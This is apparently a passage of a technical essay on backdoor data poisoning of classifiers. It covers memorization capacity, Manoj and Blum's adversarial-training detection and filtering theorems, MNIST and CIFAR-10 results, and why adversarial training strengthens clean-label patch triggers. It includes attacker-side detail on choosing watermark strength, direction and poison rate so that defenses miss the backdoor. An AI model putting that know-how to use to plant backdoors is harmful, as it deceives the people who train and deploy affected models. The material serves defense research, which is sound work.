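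3. The rest of the watermark lies in unused directions, where the model is free to give it weight.

This suggests that $d$ must be larger than roughly $s/\gamma^2$. The 2021 proof needed $d$ to be larger than $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, up to a constant. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), lowered this to $(s+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. For $s=100$ and $\delta=1\%$, the new expression is about one ninth of the old one.

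The watermark can also be very faint. If it adds only $(0, 0.01)$ in the two-dimensional example, the rule $\text{sign}(x_1+200x_2)$ still gives a perfect backdoor. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows by a different argument that an arbitrarily small watermark can work when clean data lie in a subspace. In that paper, the attacker watermarks random examples from both classes and gives them all the target label, so some of the poisons are correctly labeled.

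A model needs a large weight to respond to a faint watermark, and a learner can rule out large weights. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that requires every example to score at least 1 in the direction of its label, with a weight vector of length at most $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest margin the clean data allow. To fit both a negative input and its stamped, relabeled version, the watermark must raise the score from −1 or below to +1 or above. It can raise the score by at most its length times $1/\gamma$, so it must be at least $2\gamma$ long. If the attacker's watermarks are no longer than $\gamma$ and there are enough poisons, the learner cannot fit all the data, and the remaining errors suggest poisoning. But this requires knowing the clean margin, and the result does not guarantee that the rule with the fewest errors is free of the backdoor.

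### Data that leave no room

Linear models have zero capacity when the data fill the space. If ordinary inputs cover a whole disc centered on the origin and the true boundary is a line through the center, any other line through the center misclassifies the inputs in two wedges of the disc. Only the true boundary is perfect on ordinary data, so an attacker has nothing to adjust. Manoj and Blum prove this for data filling any convex body (a solid shape without dents or holes) in any number of dimensions, excluding points exactly on the true boundary. In $d$ dimensions these linear models have a VC dimension of $d$, so a model can be quite flexible and still have no room for a backdoor.

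More flexible rules can have room for a backdoor even when the data leave no gaps. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule changes label $s$ times along the way, and the learner's rules may change label up to $d$ times. Relabeling one isolated point takes two extra changes, and a single point has zero probability, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

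For example, let the true label be +1 above 0.5 and −1 below, and let the learner use rules that change label up to three times. An attacker could replace every input labeled −1 with exactly 0.2 and change its label to +1. The learner can then fit a rule that is wrong at 0.2 and right everywhere else. This "watermark" erases the whole input, so it is not much like a stamp on a picture. But the example shows that room for a backdoor can come from unused flexibility in the model as well as from unused directions in the data.

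### Almost enough room

Zero capacity rules out only perfect backdoors, so its protection is limited. If ordinary inputs in the two-dimensional example vary slightly in the second direction, with $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.01 and 0.01, the data fill a thin rectangle. This is a convex body, so the capacity is zero. Yet $\text{sign}(x_1+2x_2)$ mislabels only 0.5% of ordinary inputs and still gives every stamped input the label +1.

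In this case, the poison rate determines which rule makes fewer training errors. The true rule gets every poison wrong, while the backdoored rule gets 0.5% of the clean examples wrong. If poisons make up 1% of the training set, the backdoored rule makes fewer errors, so a learner that minimizes training errors will choose it.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, developed a theory for data of this kind. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud, densest at its center and thinning out in all directions, and study linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. A share $\phi$ of the training set consists of mislabeled examples from one class, stamped with a watermark of strength $\alpha$. At test time the watermark has a fixed strength, as a sticker on a real sign would. The attack then depends on how much weight the model gives to the watermark's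 direction. With squared loss, and a watermark unrelated to the difference between the classes, that weight is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+K\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $K$ do not depend on $\alpha$. It peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/K}$ and then falls, so stamping the poisons more strongly can make the attack weaker. A model needs only a small weight to fit poisons with a very strong watermark, and a small weight does little for the fixed watermark at test time. If the training watermark is too weak, the model would need a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

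The poison rate enters through $A$ and $K$, both roughly proportional to $\phi$ when $\phi$ is small. So an attacker whose share of the data falls to a quarter should stamp the poisons about twice as strongly, and can still achieve only about half the weight. Manoj and Blum's result does not depend on the poison rate because their learner fits every training example whenever some rule can fit them all, but a learner that penalizes large weights may leave some poisons unfitted.

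Flynn and colleagues also prove, for squared loss, that the most damaging watermark lies in the direction where clean data vary least, the counterpart of an unused direction. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest. The same patterns appeared when Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poisons. As the strength used in training increased, the attack success rate of a two-by-two-pixel patch rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising.

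### Deep networks

The definition of memorization capacity applies to any collection of rules, including those a neural network can represent. Some capacity is easy to find for common image data. For example, the corner pixels that Gu and colleagues used on MNIST are dark in every ordinary image, so even a linear model could put weight on one of them without lowering its accuracy on clean images. A deep network that can represent the same rule has at least as much capacity.

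The guarantee that training will find the backdoor is harder to extend to large neural networks. It requires many more examples than the VC dimension, and a large network's VC dimension can exceed the size of its training set. Manoj and Blum caution that such arguments do not explain why neural networks generalize. They say this about a separate result, on using adversarial training to detect poisons, but the guarantee for attacks rests on the same kind of argument. Many rules may fit a large network's training data, and its memorization capacity does not determine which one the network learns. The evidence that networks usually learn the watermark comes from experiments.

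Peinemann and colleagues prove a theorem for multilayer networks, but only under restrictive conditions. The network must be very wide, its weights must stay close to their random starting values, and training must follow an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent. They also note that earlier bounds on attack success for neural networks become impractical when there are very few poisoned examples.

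These later theories are mostly about how well a given attack works, which capacity does not measure. Manoj's thesis keeps the 2021 definition and both central theorems unchanged.

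## Adversarial training when the watermark is within its range

If the perturbation set contains the watermark, adversarial training also tests the model on watermarked copies of the clean examples. A model with a backdoor misclassifies many of these copies, even though it does well on the unaltered examples.

### How the labels conflict

Suppose stamping the watermark is one of the alterations adversarial training considers. To have no robust loss on a clean photograph of a dog, the model must then classify both the photograph and its stamped version as "dog". But if the attacker has added a stamped copy of the same photograph to the training set with the label "bird", the model must classify the stamped image as "bird" to fit the poison. It cannot do both, so at least one of the two examples adds to the robust loss.

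If the attacker used a different dog, the conflict is less strict, because a very flexible model could classify one stamped dog as "dog" and the other as "bird". But with many clean dogs and many poisons, it would have to separate two groups of stamped dogs that differ only by chance.

When a model can't fit both the clean examples and the poisons, minimizing robust loss favors fitting the clean examples, because there are more of them. The true rule gets every clean example right under every alteration, because the alterations never change the true label. It gets every poison wrong, because the poisons are mislabeled, so its robust loss equals the poison rate. A model with a working backdoor fits the poisons, but stamping the watermark on almost any clean example from outside the target class changes its answer. With ten equal classes and 1% poisons, the true rule has a robust loss of 1%,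 while a perfectly backdoored model has a robust loss of at least 89%.

### The conflict in two dimensions

The earlier two-dimensional example, with $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows this exactly. There the true label is the sign of $x_1$, and the attacker adds $(0,1)$ to ordinary negative inputs $(x_1,0)$ and relabels them +1. Let the perturbation set contain just two alterations, leaving the input alone and adding the watermark. Now consider the rules

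$$\text{sign}(x_1+w\,x_2), \qquad 0\le w\le 1.$$

A clean negative input scores $x_1+w$ when stamped, so the rule fails on it if $x_1$ is closer to zero than $w$. This happens for a share $w$ of the negative inputs, or $w/2$ of all clean inputs. The rule is right on every clean positive input. A poison also scores $x_1+w$, but its label is +1, so the rule fails on the other $1-w$ of them. With poison rate $a$, the robust loss is

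$$(1-a)\frac{w}{2}+a(1-w)=a+\frac{w(1-3a)}{2}.$$

If $a$ is below one third, the best choice is $w=0$, which is the true rule. At one third, there are as many poisons as clean negative inputs they conflict with. At 1% poisons, the true rule has a robust loss of 1%, and the rule with $w=1$ has 49.5%. Under ordinary training, a rule with $w$ above 1 does better than the true rule because it fits every example, clean and poisoned.

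The formula assumes plenty of data. With only one clean negative input at $(-0.9,0)$ and one poison at $(-0.6,1)$, the rule with $w=0.7$ has no robust loss. A rule can achieve this only when every clean negative input lies farther from the boundary than every poison. With 99 clean negative inputs, the chance of that is 1% for one poison and about 1 in 5,000 for two.

The ranges researchers use for images are symmetric, so training can subtract any change it can add. Subtracting the watermark from the poison $(-0.6,1)$ gives $(-0.6,0)$, an ordinary negative input, and adversarial training requires the answer +1 there. A line through the origin that gives this answer is wrong on every clean input. With a symmetric range, even one poison and one clean example can be enough to rule out zero robust loss.

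### The detection theorem

Manoj and Blum turned this conflict into a test for poisoned data. In symbols, the robust loss of a rule $h$ on a training set $S$ is

$$L_{\text{rob}}(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\text{patch}}\;\mathbf{1}\left[h(\text{patch}(x))\neq y\right].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the rule disagrees with the training label under any alteration in the set, including none, and 0 otherwise. Given an error tolerance $\varepsilon$, the test is short:

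1. Find the rule in $H$ with the lowest robust loss on the whole training set.
2. If that loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, keep the rule.
3. Otherwise, reject the training set as corrupted.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this defeats the attacker: the learner either has a rule that resists every watermark in the perturbation set or knows that the data are bad. The number of examples it needs is, up to a constant factor,

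$$\frac{\text{VC}(L_{\text{rob}})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\text{VC}(L_{\text{rob}})$ is the VC dimension measured with the robust loss in place of plain labels.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the training set contains many poisons, yet some rule has almost no robust loss on both clean and poisoned examples. Since the rule does well on enough clean examples, adding the watermark to a new example from the non-target class should rarely change the rule's answer. But the rule also fits enough poisons that it should give the target label to nearly all new watermarked examples from that class. These cannot both be true, so the robust loss must stay high.

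With only a few poisoned examples, the loss may stay below the threshold, and the learner then keeps a rule trained on poisoned data. The rule is still safe. If its robust loss on the whole training set is at most $2\varepsilon$, its loss on the clean part is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-a)$, which is about 2% for $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a poison rate of $a=1\%$. With two equally common classes, a robust loss of 2% on new data caps the attack success rate at about 4%. But if the non-target class made up only 2% of the data, a backdoor could succeed every time at the same loss, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small compared with the rarer class's share of the data. Manoj and Blum assume that each class makes up at least 2% of the data.

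### What the theorem assumes

Besides the earlier assumption that the true rule belongs to $H$, the guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The learner knows the perturbation set, the watermark belongs to it, and none of its alterations changes an ordinary input's true label.
- The learner can find the rule with the lowest robust loss. Manoj and Blum warn that this may take an impractical amount of computing. Efficient methods exist for linear rules when the perturbation set is convex, bounded and symmetric.
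- $\text{VC}(L_{\text{rob}})$ is finite. For some collections of rules the ordinary VC dimension is finite and this one is not. For linear rules on $d$ features with a convex, symmetric perturbation set, it is at most $d+1$.
- There are enough examples. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images with $\varepsilon=\delta=5\%$, the formula gives about 1.2 million before the constant factor, far more than the dataset holds.
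- The poisons have wrong labels.

Knowing the perturbation set is the hardest condition to meet in practice, although it doesn't require knowing what the watermark looks like. If the true rule has a large margin, for example, the set can contain all short additive changes, and the learner needs only an upper limit on the watermark's length. But someone has to guess that limit, and the attacker can exceed it.

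Some such assumption is unavoidable. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every backdoor without some information about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. They conclude that working detectors must use such information, openly or implicitly, much as Khaddaj and colleagues argued for defenses in general.

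A defender could also try to learn the watermark from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that this is possible in principle for mislabeled attacks. If a model can learn to recognize the watermark from labels, anyone else can learn it by running the same training procedure. A defender with full access to the model therefore needs no more examples than the attacker used. However, the examples must already be sorted into watermarked and unmarked, and a defender who doesn't suspect an attack won't have such a collection.

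The condition on labels matters because a training set full of clean-label poisons can pass the test undetected. A stamped bird labeled "bird" is correctly labeled, so the true rule has no robust loss on it, provided that altering the stamped image further doesn't change what it shows. The model that passes should still resist a watermark within the range, because it must classify the clean dogs in the training set as "dog" even when they are stamped.

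### A trial on handwritten digits

In 2021, Manoj and Blum ran the test on MNIST because adversarial training already works well on the clean digits, so an increase in robust loss would stand out. Their watermark was an X in the top left corner with a strength of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adversarial training used an L-infinity range of 0.3, which covers the X and every other change of up to 0.3 per pixel.

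Manoj and Blum trained a small network, with two convolutional layers, for only two epochs. The search for the worst alteration took 40 steps of 0.01 from each of ten random starting points. They did not try to tune these settings. They measured robust loss on 5,000 randomly chosen training images, so the result is within about 0.02 of the true figure with 99% probability.

These are the results when the target label was 0. Both columns of measured robust loss are for adversarial training.

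| Poison rate | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training robust loss | Estimated training robust loss | Test robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The estimate does not come from Manoj and Blum. It is a simple calculation that assumes the model gets every poison wrong and does as well on clean digits as it did without any poisons:

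$$a+(1-a)\times 0.09.$$

Up to a 20% poison rate, the estimate is within the sampling error of the measured loss. At 30%, the measured loss is 0.05 higher than the estimate because the model also got worse on clean digits. Replacing 0.09 in the estimate with that model's robust loss on test images, 0.19, gives 0.43, which is closer to the measured 0.41.

Errors on the unaltered training images support the same interpretation. Under adversarial training, the error rate was 2% without poisons and rose to 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% as the poison rate increased. It was always two to three percentage points above the poison rate, which means the model fitted almost none of the poisons. Under ordinary training, the error rate was 1% at every poison rate, so the model fitted nearly all of them.

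The other nine target labels gave much the same results. Against adversarial training, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time at poison rates up to 20%, and 3–6% of the time at 30%. Error on ordinary test digits rose slightly, from 1–2% under ordinary training to 2–4% at poison rates up to 20% and 4–6% at 30%.

This is good evidence that the conflict works as described, although the trial does not meet the theorem's conditions. It has ten classes instead of two, the search only approximates the worst alteration, and a neural network can be too flexible for the formula to apply. A low robust loss is also unusually easy to get on MNIST.

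### Why low poison rates are hard to notice

The robust loss is much less useful for detecting poisoning than for defending against it. By the estimate above, each percentage point of poison adds only about 0.009 to the training robust loss, so a 1% poison rate would raise it from 0.09 to about 0.10. That would hardly look suspicious, because the training robust loss without poisons already varied between 0.07 and 0.09 in the ten sets of results. The 0.02% poison rate that Chen and colleagues needed for their blended attack would add about 0.0002.

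Measuring the loss on all 60,000 training images instead of 5,000 would reduce the sampling error to about 0.007. But the defender would still have to know what the loss should be without poisons, and a defender with a single dataset of uncertain origin has nothing to compare it with. The normal loss is also higher on harder data. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, it is about 0.25 on test images.

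The alarm can also be misleading at high poison rates. At 15% and 20%, the training robust losses of 0.24 and 0.27 would make a careful learner reject the data. Yet the models trained on that data were about as robust on test images as the one trained without poisons, and the backdoor hardly worked. The training loss was high because the poisons that the models correctly did not fit counted as errors. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that a learner needs a clean validation set to be sure such a model is robust.

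An attacker who uses few poisons to avoid notice may need a stronger watermark. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives that, for models that behave linearly, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as the poison rate to the power −1/2, so using 100 times fewer poisons requires a watermark ten times as strong. If an X of strength 0.1 were just enough at a 5% poison rate, it would need strength 1, or full brightness, at 0.05%. That is far beyond a training range of 0.3, so adversarial training would no longer cover the stamped versions of clean digits. But networks that learn their own features need not follow this rule.

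The trial does not establish how well the defense itself works at such rates. The lowest nonzero rate Manoj and Blum tried was 5%, or more than 3,000 poisons. With only a few poisons, the model is unlikely to learn them if doing so makes it less robust on thousands of clean digits. But a large network may be able to learn them without losing any robustness.

### When a network can fit both

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), Dong, Xu and colleagues trained large networks on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, using a range of 8/255. The standard method, which trains only on altered images, failed to converge. But TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. The network had memorized the random label of nearly every image and still gave that label under the alterations that the search found.

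TRADES penalizes both errors on the unaltered image and any difference between the model's predictions for the unaltered and altered versions. The network mostly memorized the unaltered images in the first 25 epochs and learned to keep its predictions stable only later. The standard method has to do both at once, and Dong and colleagues found that its gradients changed too abruptly for training to converge. When they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on altered ones, the standard objective converged on random labels too.

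So a network can have a low robust loss on wrongly labeled images as long as they are not too close to correctly labeled ones. Photos of two different dogs usually differ by much more than 8/255 at many pixels, so the ranges around them do not overlap. A large network trained for long enough might give the target label to everything in the range around a poisoned dog photo and the right label to everything in the range around a clean one. Memorizing poisons one by one would not necessarily create a backdoor that works on new images. But it would make the robust loss low, so the learner could no longer take a low loss as proof that the model resists the watermark.

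Dong and colleagues did not study backdoors, and random labels are a more extreme case than a few poisoned examples. Their result still shows why we can infer little about long training of a large network from two epochs on MNIST. Manoj and Blum listed as an open question how far adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning.

### Filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem

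A learner who rejects a dataset may still want a model. They could find and delete the poisoned examples before training, or use a training method that works despite them. Manoj and Blum proved that, for mislabeled attacks within a known perturbation set, a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other.

They define success in both problems as producing a model with low robust loss on new data. A filter succeeds if minimizing robust loss on the examples it keeps produces such a model, so it may leave in a few poisoned examples. A robust learner succeeds if it produces such a model directly from the poisoned data.

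Running a filter and then training adversarially on the remaining examples gives a robust learner. The proof allows a poison rate of up to one third and requires the filter to keep nearly all the clean examples. The training has to be adversarial because a model trained ordinarily on a perfectly filtered dataset could still be easy to fool with other small changes, even though it would learn no backdoor. On MNIST, ordinary training without any poisons had a robust loss of 1.00.

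The reverse direction turns a robust learner into a filter:

1. Minimize robust loss on the full training set. If the loss is already low, return the set unchanged.
2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two equal halves.
3. Run the robust learner on each half, which gives two models.
4. Use each model to label the half it did not train on, and mark every example where its answer differs from the training label.
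5. Delete all the marked examples.

This works because a robust model labels a stamped dog "dog", while the poisoned data labels it "bird". On clean examples, the model's prediction rarely differs from the given label. Splitting the data ensures that no model evaluates an example it may have memorized.

Suppose 60,000 training examples include 6,000 poisons and the robust learner's error is 1%. The proof then guarantees, with high probability, that at most 360 poisons remain and at most 1,200 clean examples are deleted. The MNIST results suggest similar figures. At a 15% poison rate, the adversarially trained model gave 1% of stamped digits the target label and misread 3% of clean test digits. A similar model would mark about 99% of the poisons and 3% of the clean digits, though it would probably do somewhat worse if trained on only half the data.

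This direction allows a poison rate of at most one sixth, and the robust learner must tolerate twice the actual rate because a random split can put more of the poisoned examples in one half than in the other. Manoj and Blum attribute the gap between one third and one sixth to their proof technique. Manoj restated both results in 2025 with the same limits.

The equivalence means that avoiding an explicit filtering step doesn't make the problem fundamentally easier. If a method reliably produces models that resist every watermark in the perturbation set, its users could also find most of the poisons by comparing the model's predictions with the training labels. So if nobody can separate the poisons from the clean examples in some dataset, no training method can reliably learn a robust model from it, at least at the poison rates the proof covers.

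The result is more about how much information the data contain than about computing time. Converting one solution into the other is fast only if the learner can minimize robust loss efficiently, as with linear rules and suitable perturbation sets. The filter also relies on the poisoned examples being mislabeled. If a stamped image of a bird is correctly labeled, a robust model's prediction matches the label, so step 4 would leave such clean-label poisons in place.

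A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a finished model that may have a backdoor and combines its outputs on randomly chosen inputs. The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong results on some inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user can pick a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results. An attacker who has corrupted the output for one particular pair cannot predict which inputs the user will choose, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right.

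For machine-learning models, the method requires the true labels to closely follow a known type of function, such as a linear or polynomial one. It does not contradict the equivalence, because it repairs a given model and has no poisoned training set to filter. If the defender did have the training set, the repaired model's outputs would presumably differ from the labels of mislabeled poisons, which would help the defender find them.

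## Why adversarial training strengthens some backdoors and removes others

In the MNIST trial of Manoj and Blum, adversarial training cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 100% to about 5% or less. Experiments published a year earlier had found that adversarial training made backdoors work several times as often. The MNIST trial used wrong labels and a watermark that fitted inside the perturbation set, while the earlier experiments kept every label correct and used patches that changed pixels by far more than the set allowed.

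### Patches that gain from adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same poisoned data, one ordinarily and one adversarially. They took images of the target class, left the labels alone and added a small patch in the bottom right corner. The patch measured three by three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet, where the images are larger. The L-infinity range was 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the other two. These are the results at a 5% poison rate:

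| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under a standard attack with small alterations from 0% to 93.4% on MNIST and from 0% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10. An owner who measured only clean accuracy and resistance to such attacks would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

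A poison rate of 5% is high for a clean-label attack, since on CIFAR-10 it amounts to half of the target class. (ImageNet has a thousand classes, so there the 5% can only be a share of something smaller than the whole dataset.) But the effect also appeared with fewer poisons, smaller patches and other designs. Each row below changes one thing about the basic CIFAR-10 attack:

| Change to the attack | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
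|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Two-by-two patch | 47.1% | 99.9% |
| Single pixel | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% |
| 2.5% poison rate | 30.8% | 95.4% |
| 1% poison rate | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| More complex pattern | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Blue removed from a small area | 33.5% | 72.4% |

Weng and colleagues saw the same rise with interval bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's output over all allowed alterations instead of searching for the worst one. On CIFAR-10 with a 0.5% poisoning rate, this training raised attack success from 81.8% to 100%.

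One result fits the pattern less well. Adding layers that filter out noise inside the network gave the CIFAR-10 model no resistance to adversarial examples, yet the attack's success rate still rose from 64.1% to 99.6%. So something other than robustness can also make a patch trigger more effective.

The study also tested two filters that use a network's activations, the values its internal units take for each image, to detect poisons. Spectral signatures removes the images whose activations lie farthest from the average for their label. Activation clustering splits the images with one label into two groups and removes the suspicious group. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and clean-label poison rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, poisons made up 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images that spectral signatures removed. Removing images from the target class at random would have worked about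 as well, because poisons made up 50%, 10% and 5% of that class. Activation clustering did no better.

Both filters usually did much better in the comparison case. At the two higher rates, for instance, clustering removed only poisons. But the comparison case was a mislabeled attack on an ordinarily trained network, so it differed in both labels and training method. The results therefore can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of correct labels.

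Weng and colleagues tested an unlearning method that reconstructs a likely watermark from the finished model, then trains the model to ignore it. With the more complex pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after unlearning was 39.3% when the poisoned examples were mislabeled and the model was trained ordinarily, and 1.2% when the examples were correctly labeled and the model was adversarially trained. They suggest that adversarial training makes the watermark easier to reconstruct. But the two cases differ in labeling as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

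### Why a patch gains

Weng and colleagues attribute the rise in backdoor success to the features each kind of training favors. Images contain many faint patterns that predict the label well but can be erased or reversed by a small alteration. An ordinary model relies on these non-robust features. Adversarial training disrupts them in every training image, so the model has to rely on larger, clearer features, such as a high-contrast patch that always appears with the label "bird". As evidence, they compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. The adversarially trained ImageNet network relied more on features that a person would also recognize.

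The earlier calculation of how hard training pushes on the watermark's weight leads to the same conclusion. For a correctly labeled bird with a score of 5 from the rest of the image, the force was only 0.007. If the search for the worst alteration lowers that score to 1, the force rises to 0.27, about 40 times as strong. Turner and colleagues had to make their birds harder to recognize before adding the watermark, but adversarial training does this to every image, so the attacker doesn't need to.

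The search can weaken the patch as well, but only by as much as the cap allows. A result for linear models shows how little that is. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied models that predict a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. Under an L-infinity cap of $\varepsilon$, the worst alteration gives a squared error of

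$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left(y-\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\right)^2=\Big(|y-\langle\theta,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\sum_i|\theta_i|\Big)^2.$$

Every weight therefore adds to the worst-case error in proportion to its size. A feature that varies by $A$ levels needs a weight of $1/A$ to move the prediction by one unit, and that weight adds $\varepsilon/A$ to the error. With a cap of $\varepsilon = 8$ levels, a patch pixel that goes from black to white adds 0.03. A texture that varies by 10 levels adds 0.8, and one that varies by 5 levels adds 1.6, which is more than the one unit it contributes to the prediction. Training under this cap therefore discourages the model from using faint textures but has little effect on its use of the patch.

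This also explains why adversarial training strengthened the backdoor that uses a patch with the blue removed, even though Weng and colleagues describe that patch as non-robust from a human point of view. Setting blue to zero can easily change a pixel's blue value by 100 levels, which is large by the only measure that L-infinity training uses.

### The same effect with natural shortcuts

Moayeri and colleagues studied natural spurious correlations, such as backgrounds. They divided features into core features, which determine $y$, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core features. In their linear model, L-infinity adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features only when the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core features.

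L2 adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious feature regardless of the feature's scale. Under an L2 cap, the penalty in the formula is the length of the weight vector. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two features reduces that length from 1 to about 0.71, so using a spurious feature alongside a core one makes the model harder to attack. Under an L-infinity cap, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1, so the same split gains nothing. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a third of the weight has the same effect on the model's output, and L-infinity training favors the spurious feature too.

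They then compared ordinary ImageNet models with 20 adversarially trained ones, which covered two network sizes, two kinds of range (L2 and L-infinity) and five sizes of each range. One test pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one, and measured how much accuracy dropped with the random backgrounds. The drop was larger than for the ordinary model in nine of the ten L2 models and five of the ten L-infinity models. The largest drop was 18.9%, against 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same size.

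On the task of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, all ten L2 models and six of the ten L-infinity models depended more on the background. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, also fell by more than expected from the models' lower clean accuracy, but this did not happen on a set of blurred and noisy images, where the backgrounds still match the objects.

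Only about half of the L-infinity models were worse. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a black-and-white patch nearly always varies on a larger scale than the object, but a background may not.

Another of their experiments used a feature more like a planted watermark. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one, keeping all labels correct. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A spurious feature can thus make a model look more robust than it would be without that feature.

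All of these spurious features come with correct labels, so they support the finding on clean-label patches but provide little evidence about mislabeled patches, where the image and the label conflict.

### Larger ranges and shifted pixels

Gao and colleagues responded to Weng and colleagues in a 2022 preprint by varying the size and type of the perturbation set. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a clean-label, three-by-three-pixel checkerboard patch at a 0.5% poison rate. With L-infinity ranges up to 12/255, attack success rose with the range until it reached 100%, at a clean accuracy of about 80%. At 16/255, attack success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell to about 70%.

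They call the earlier finding incomplete because it overlooked the size of the range. That seems a little harsh, since Weng and colleagues did vary the range and reported the same trend throughout. The new experiments show that the trend eventually reverses, but with a loss of accuracy that few model owners would accept. It is unclear why it reverses, since a change of 16 levels is still tiny compared with the change a checkerboard makes to the pixels it covers.

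Spatial adversarial training worked much better. Its search moves pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their values directly. With the smallest range tested, 0.025, attack success on the same patch fell to about 0% and clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. This range limits how far the parameters of the shift may depart from the values that leave the image unchanged, so it is not comparable to an L-infinity cap.

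Gao and colleagues suggest that small shifts easily distort a patch. Shifting a checkerboard of single black and white pixels by half a pixel averages neighboring squares into gray. This changes each value by about 128 levels, 16 times the maximum allowed in an 8/255 range, while the same shift barely changes a smooth area of sky or fur.

Spatial training has the opposite weakness. It reduced the success rate of a blended Hello Kitty picture only to about 80%, because a faint picture that covers the whole image survives small shifts. L-infinity training with a range of 4/255 cut the success rate of the same mislabeled blend from 98.47% to 4.56%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%.

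The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues added more attacks, which mostly followed the same division. Spatial training removed another kind of patch. A clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to the whole image resisted spatial training, but L-infinity training at 12/255 removed it, with clean accuracy of about 78%. Either method easily removed warping, which bends the image slightly.

The type of watermark matters more than whether the labels are correct. L-infinity training removed the clean-label waves, but in the preprint it failed against both clean-label and mislabeled patches. Mislabeled patches did require a larger spatial range than clean-label ones. In the journal version, ranges of 0.025 or 0.05 greatly weakened clean-label patches, while mislabeled patches required 0.075 in most cases, and even that range failed at a 10% poison rate.

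Searching for the worst alteration is worth the extra computation because random alterations weaken backdoors much less. In the preprint, random noise that lowered clean accuracy to 86.92%, about as much as adversarial training with the 4/255 range did, left the blend with a success rate of 56.86%. Random shifts left a patch with a success rate of 44.98%, compared with 3.03% for spatial adversarial training at a similar accuracy. The journal version also tested mixup and CutMix, which train on combinations of images, and found that they weakened clean-label patches but did poorly against mislabeled ones.

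*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) helps explain why a pixel-by-pixel search misses patches. It ran standard adversarial attacks on backdoored image classifiers to see whether the attacks would end up at the target label, and found that the region of inputs the backdoor controls is far from most ordinary images. If the search never gets near a patched image, adversarial training can't correct the model on patched images.

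In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They started with two backdoored versions of the model, one triggered by a faint watermark across the whole image and the other by a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner. For 256 clean images, they searched for the alteration that most changed the model's internal representation, without using the watermark or the target label.

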